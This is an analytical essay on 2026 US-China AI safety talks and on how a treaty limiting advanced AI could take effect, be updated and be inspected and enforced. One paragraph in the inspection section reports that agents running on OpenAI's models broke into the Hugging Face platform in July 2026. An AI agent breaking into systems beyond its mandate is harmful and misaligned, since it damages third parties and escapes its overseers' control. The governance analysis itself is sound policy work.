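The summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing in May 2026 led to talks on AI safety, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Before the talks began, Chen (2026) reported in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that they would be the two governments' first official discussions devoted only to AI in Trump's second term. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first session, which took place within a round of trade consultations.

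When Xi visited Washington that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council called it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Beijing evidently kept using its own.

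Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

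In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a common threshold for sharing those reports. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Asia Society warns that the leaders' backing will produce "a channel rather than a process" without agencies able to test models and set thresholds.

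Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he described the agreement as covering any "major military operation", which is much narrower. Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. If a commander could approve the whole operation, a drone campaign with 500 targets might need only one human decision instead of 500.

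No written statement after the talks included Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in control of military AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) notes that Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control. The clearer precedent is from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the new understanding would work. They had scheduled the next session of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

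The United States and China agreed on an incident channel four months after the Beijing summit, which is fast by the standards of trade and climate talks, and no third country could delay them. But neither side has given up anything it wanted to do. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump said after Shenzhen that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he had also promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can allow. That seems right for now. Unlike Bolivia in Cancún, neither government is an isolated objector whom the other could outvote or shame.

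### What should bring a treaty into force?

If negotiators did write a treaty, they would have to decide which states must ratify it before it took effect. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear test explosions shows the risk of requiring every important state to ratify. India blocked the treaty in the Geneva disarmament conference, which decides by consensus, so supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty can take effect only when 44 named states with nuclear reactors have all ratified it, and thirty years later it is still not in force. The United States and China are among the states that have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

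The IAEA's statute had an easier condition for taking effect. It needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, and it took effect in 1957, nine months after it was signed. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs only five ratifications, including three from the council's own members, so it can take effect without any of the countries that train the largest models.

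Negotiators could have an agreement limiting advanced AI take effect once countries with a set share of the world's computing power had joined, as the Paris Agreement did with emissions. On the panel's figures, a threshold above 85% would require both the United States and China. At 80%, the agreement could take effect without China if enough other countries joined the United States, but it could not take effect without the United States even if every other country joined.

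A government that fears being bound while its rival stays free will insist on the higher figure. That demand is reasonable, and a treaty that restrained only one of the two would probably not last. But requiring ratification by every country with a large data centre would repeat the mistake of the test-ban treaty and let each of them demand concessions in return for ratifying.

### Can the limits keep up?

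METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete in half of their attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later measurements from the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic show slower growth, with a doubling about every four months. The table shows how many doublings would fit into some of the negotiations described earlier.

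| Period | Months | Doublings at four months each | Doublings at 89 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement, from adoption to entry into force | 11 | 3 | 4 |
| One mandate for the autonomous weapons talks | 24 | 6 | 8 |
| WTO fisheries agreement, from adoption to entry into force | 39 | 10 | 13 |
| Paris Agreement, from the Durban mandate to adoption | 48 | 12 | 16 |
| Uruguay Round, from launch to adoption | 87 | 22 | 30 |

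Six doublings would increase the task length from one hour to 64. Nobody knows whether the trend will continue, and most of METR's tasks involve software, so the larger numbers in the table are not forecasts. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A treaty that defined dangerous systems by such a test would have needed a new one within a few years.

Limits on computing power also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer calculations. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the number needed had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁴ calculations at the start of a two-year negotiation would take about an eighth of that at the end. A cap that nobody could lower would stay in force but no longer prevent what it was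 meant to prevent.

The procedure for changing a limit therefore matters nearly as much as the initial limit. Under the Council of Europe's convention, an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it, so one government can block it by doing nothing. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a quicker way to change its lists of controlled chemicals. If the Executive Council recommends a change and no member objects within 90 days, it passes. If one does, the full conference decides, by a two-thirds vote if necessary. Members changed the lists for the first time to add Novichok nerve agents, after an attack with one in England in March 2018 gave them an obvious reason to act. Even with this good procedure, the change took effect only in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

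An AI treaty could go further and lower its cap automatically on a fixed schedule unless members agreed to stop. The side that is content with the default has the advantage, as with the lapsed ban on digital customs duties and the empty chair at ASEAN's summit. A single objector can end a cap that expires without a fresh agreement, but has to find allies to loosen one that tightens automatically.

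Governments will be wary of signing an agreement that gets stricter automatically, and they could reasonably ask for a right to leave. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal on three months' notice. With AI, three months might be enough for most of a doubling, so other members would probably want a longer notice period.

### Who could stop an inspection?

In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. He insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by 10 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan later failed because the Soviet Union opposed it. The Soviet Union expected to lose most votes in an agency full of American allies, and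 the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working.

China would have similar doubts about an AI agency today if American allies made up the majority. Requiring separate majorities, as the Montreal Protocol does, might ease some of those doubts. But if every inspection needed a majority in both an American-led group and a Chinese-led one, each side could block inspections of itself.

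A better compromise is to let either side start an inspection and make it hard for anyone to stop one, as the rule for challenge inspections of chemical sites already does. A state that did not trust a majority of other states could then still use the agency to check on its rival. It would also have to open its own data centres when the rival asked, and agreement is most likely to fail on this point. A time limit and a cap on yearly requests might reduce the fear of harassment.

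Even when no state can block a decision, the state it targets can refuse to comply. In February 1993 the IAEA's board backed an inspection of two suspicious sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced the following month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA can refer such cases to the UN Security Council, as its board did with Iran in 2006 by 27 votes to 3. But the United States and China both have a veto there, so an AI agency that relied on the council for enforcement could not act against the two states with the most computing power. Sanctions would have to be measures other members could take without permission, such as withholding chips or resuming their own development.

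Emergencies leave even less time. In July 2026 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident. A council that needed even a day to vote would have been too late to stop the attack. An agency's director would need authority to order a short suspension at once. The suspension would lapse after a few days unless members confirmed it. An automatic end makes sense here because a mistaken order could shut down computers that hospitals and banks rely on.

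### Where trade and climate are poor guides

Much of what brings members to agreement in the WTO or at a COP depends on having many governments in the room. A lone objector faces many irritated colleagues, and the chair can look for raised flags or keep reading out the text. Two governments negotiating with each other have no such group or chair. Each must explicitly agree, so they need unanimity and can't rely on the ambiguity of silence, which has allowed many WTO and climate decisions to pass.

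Secrecy is a greater obstacle to an agreement on AI than to one on trade. Exporters soon notice an illegal tariff, and researchers can estimate a country's emissions from its fuel use. Satellites can spot a data centre that draws as much power as a city, but they cannot detect whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. To check, inspectors would need access to machines that hold commercial and military secrets. Governments might accept each other's word on customs procedures, where cheating does limited damage, but an AI agreement would have to include verification from the beginning.

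Private companies also own most of the relevant machines. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of the computing power in their data rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. A government's own customs officers carry out a tariff cut, but a limit on AI training would depend on laws that companies could lobby against or try to evade. This gives the companies influence over ratification, much as American industry had over Kyoto. But a handful of firms is easier to supervise than millions of farms and factories, if the two main governments want to do it.

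The most important difference with advanced AI is how much harm one defector could do. If a country ignores its climate pledge, warming gets a little worse, but everyone else's cuts still help. A single dangerous AI system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Scott Barrett calls problems of this kind "weakest link" problems and gives the eradication of smallpox as an example, since one infected country could have reinfected the rest.

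An agreement on advanced AI can still be worthwhile if some developers stay out. If ten developers each had a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster, independently of one another, the total risk would be nearly 10% a year. A treaty that made nine of them safe would cut it to 1%. The remaining risk would be higher if the tenth developer were more reckless than the others, or used their restraint to get ahead. A small group could therefore achieve a lot at first, but it would need a way to deal with whoever stayed out.

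Barrett's smallpox example also offers some hope, because once nearly every country had got rid of the disease, the last few gained by doing so too and had little reason to hold out. AI would be similar if governments believed that losing control of a system would hurt the country that built it as much as any other. Each would then want to stop if it could be sure that the others had stopped. But Trump said after Shenzhen, "whoever wins SI wins". A president who believes that will see a rival's restraint as an opportunity, and changing the decision rule would not alter this.
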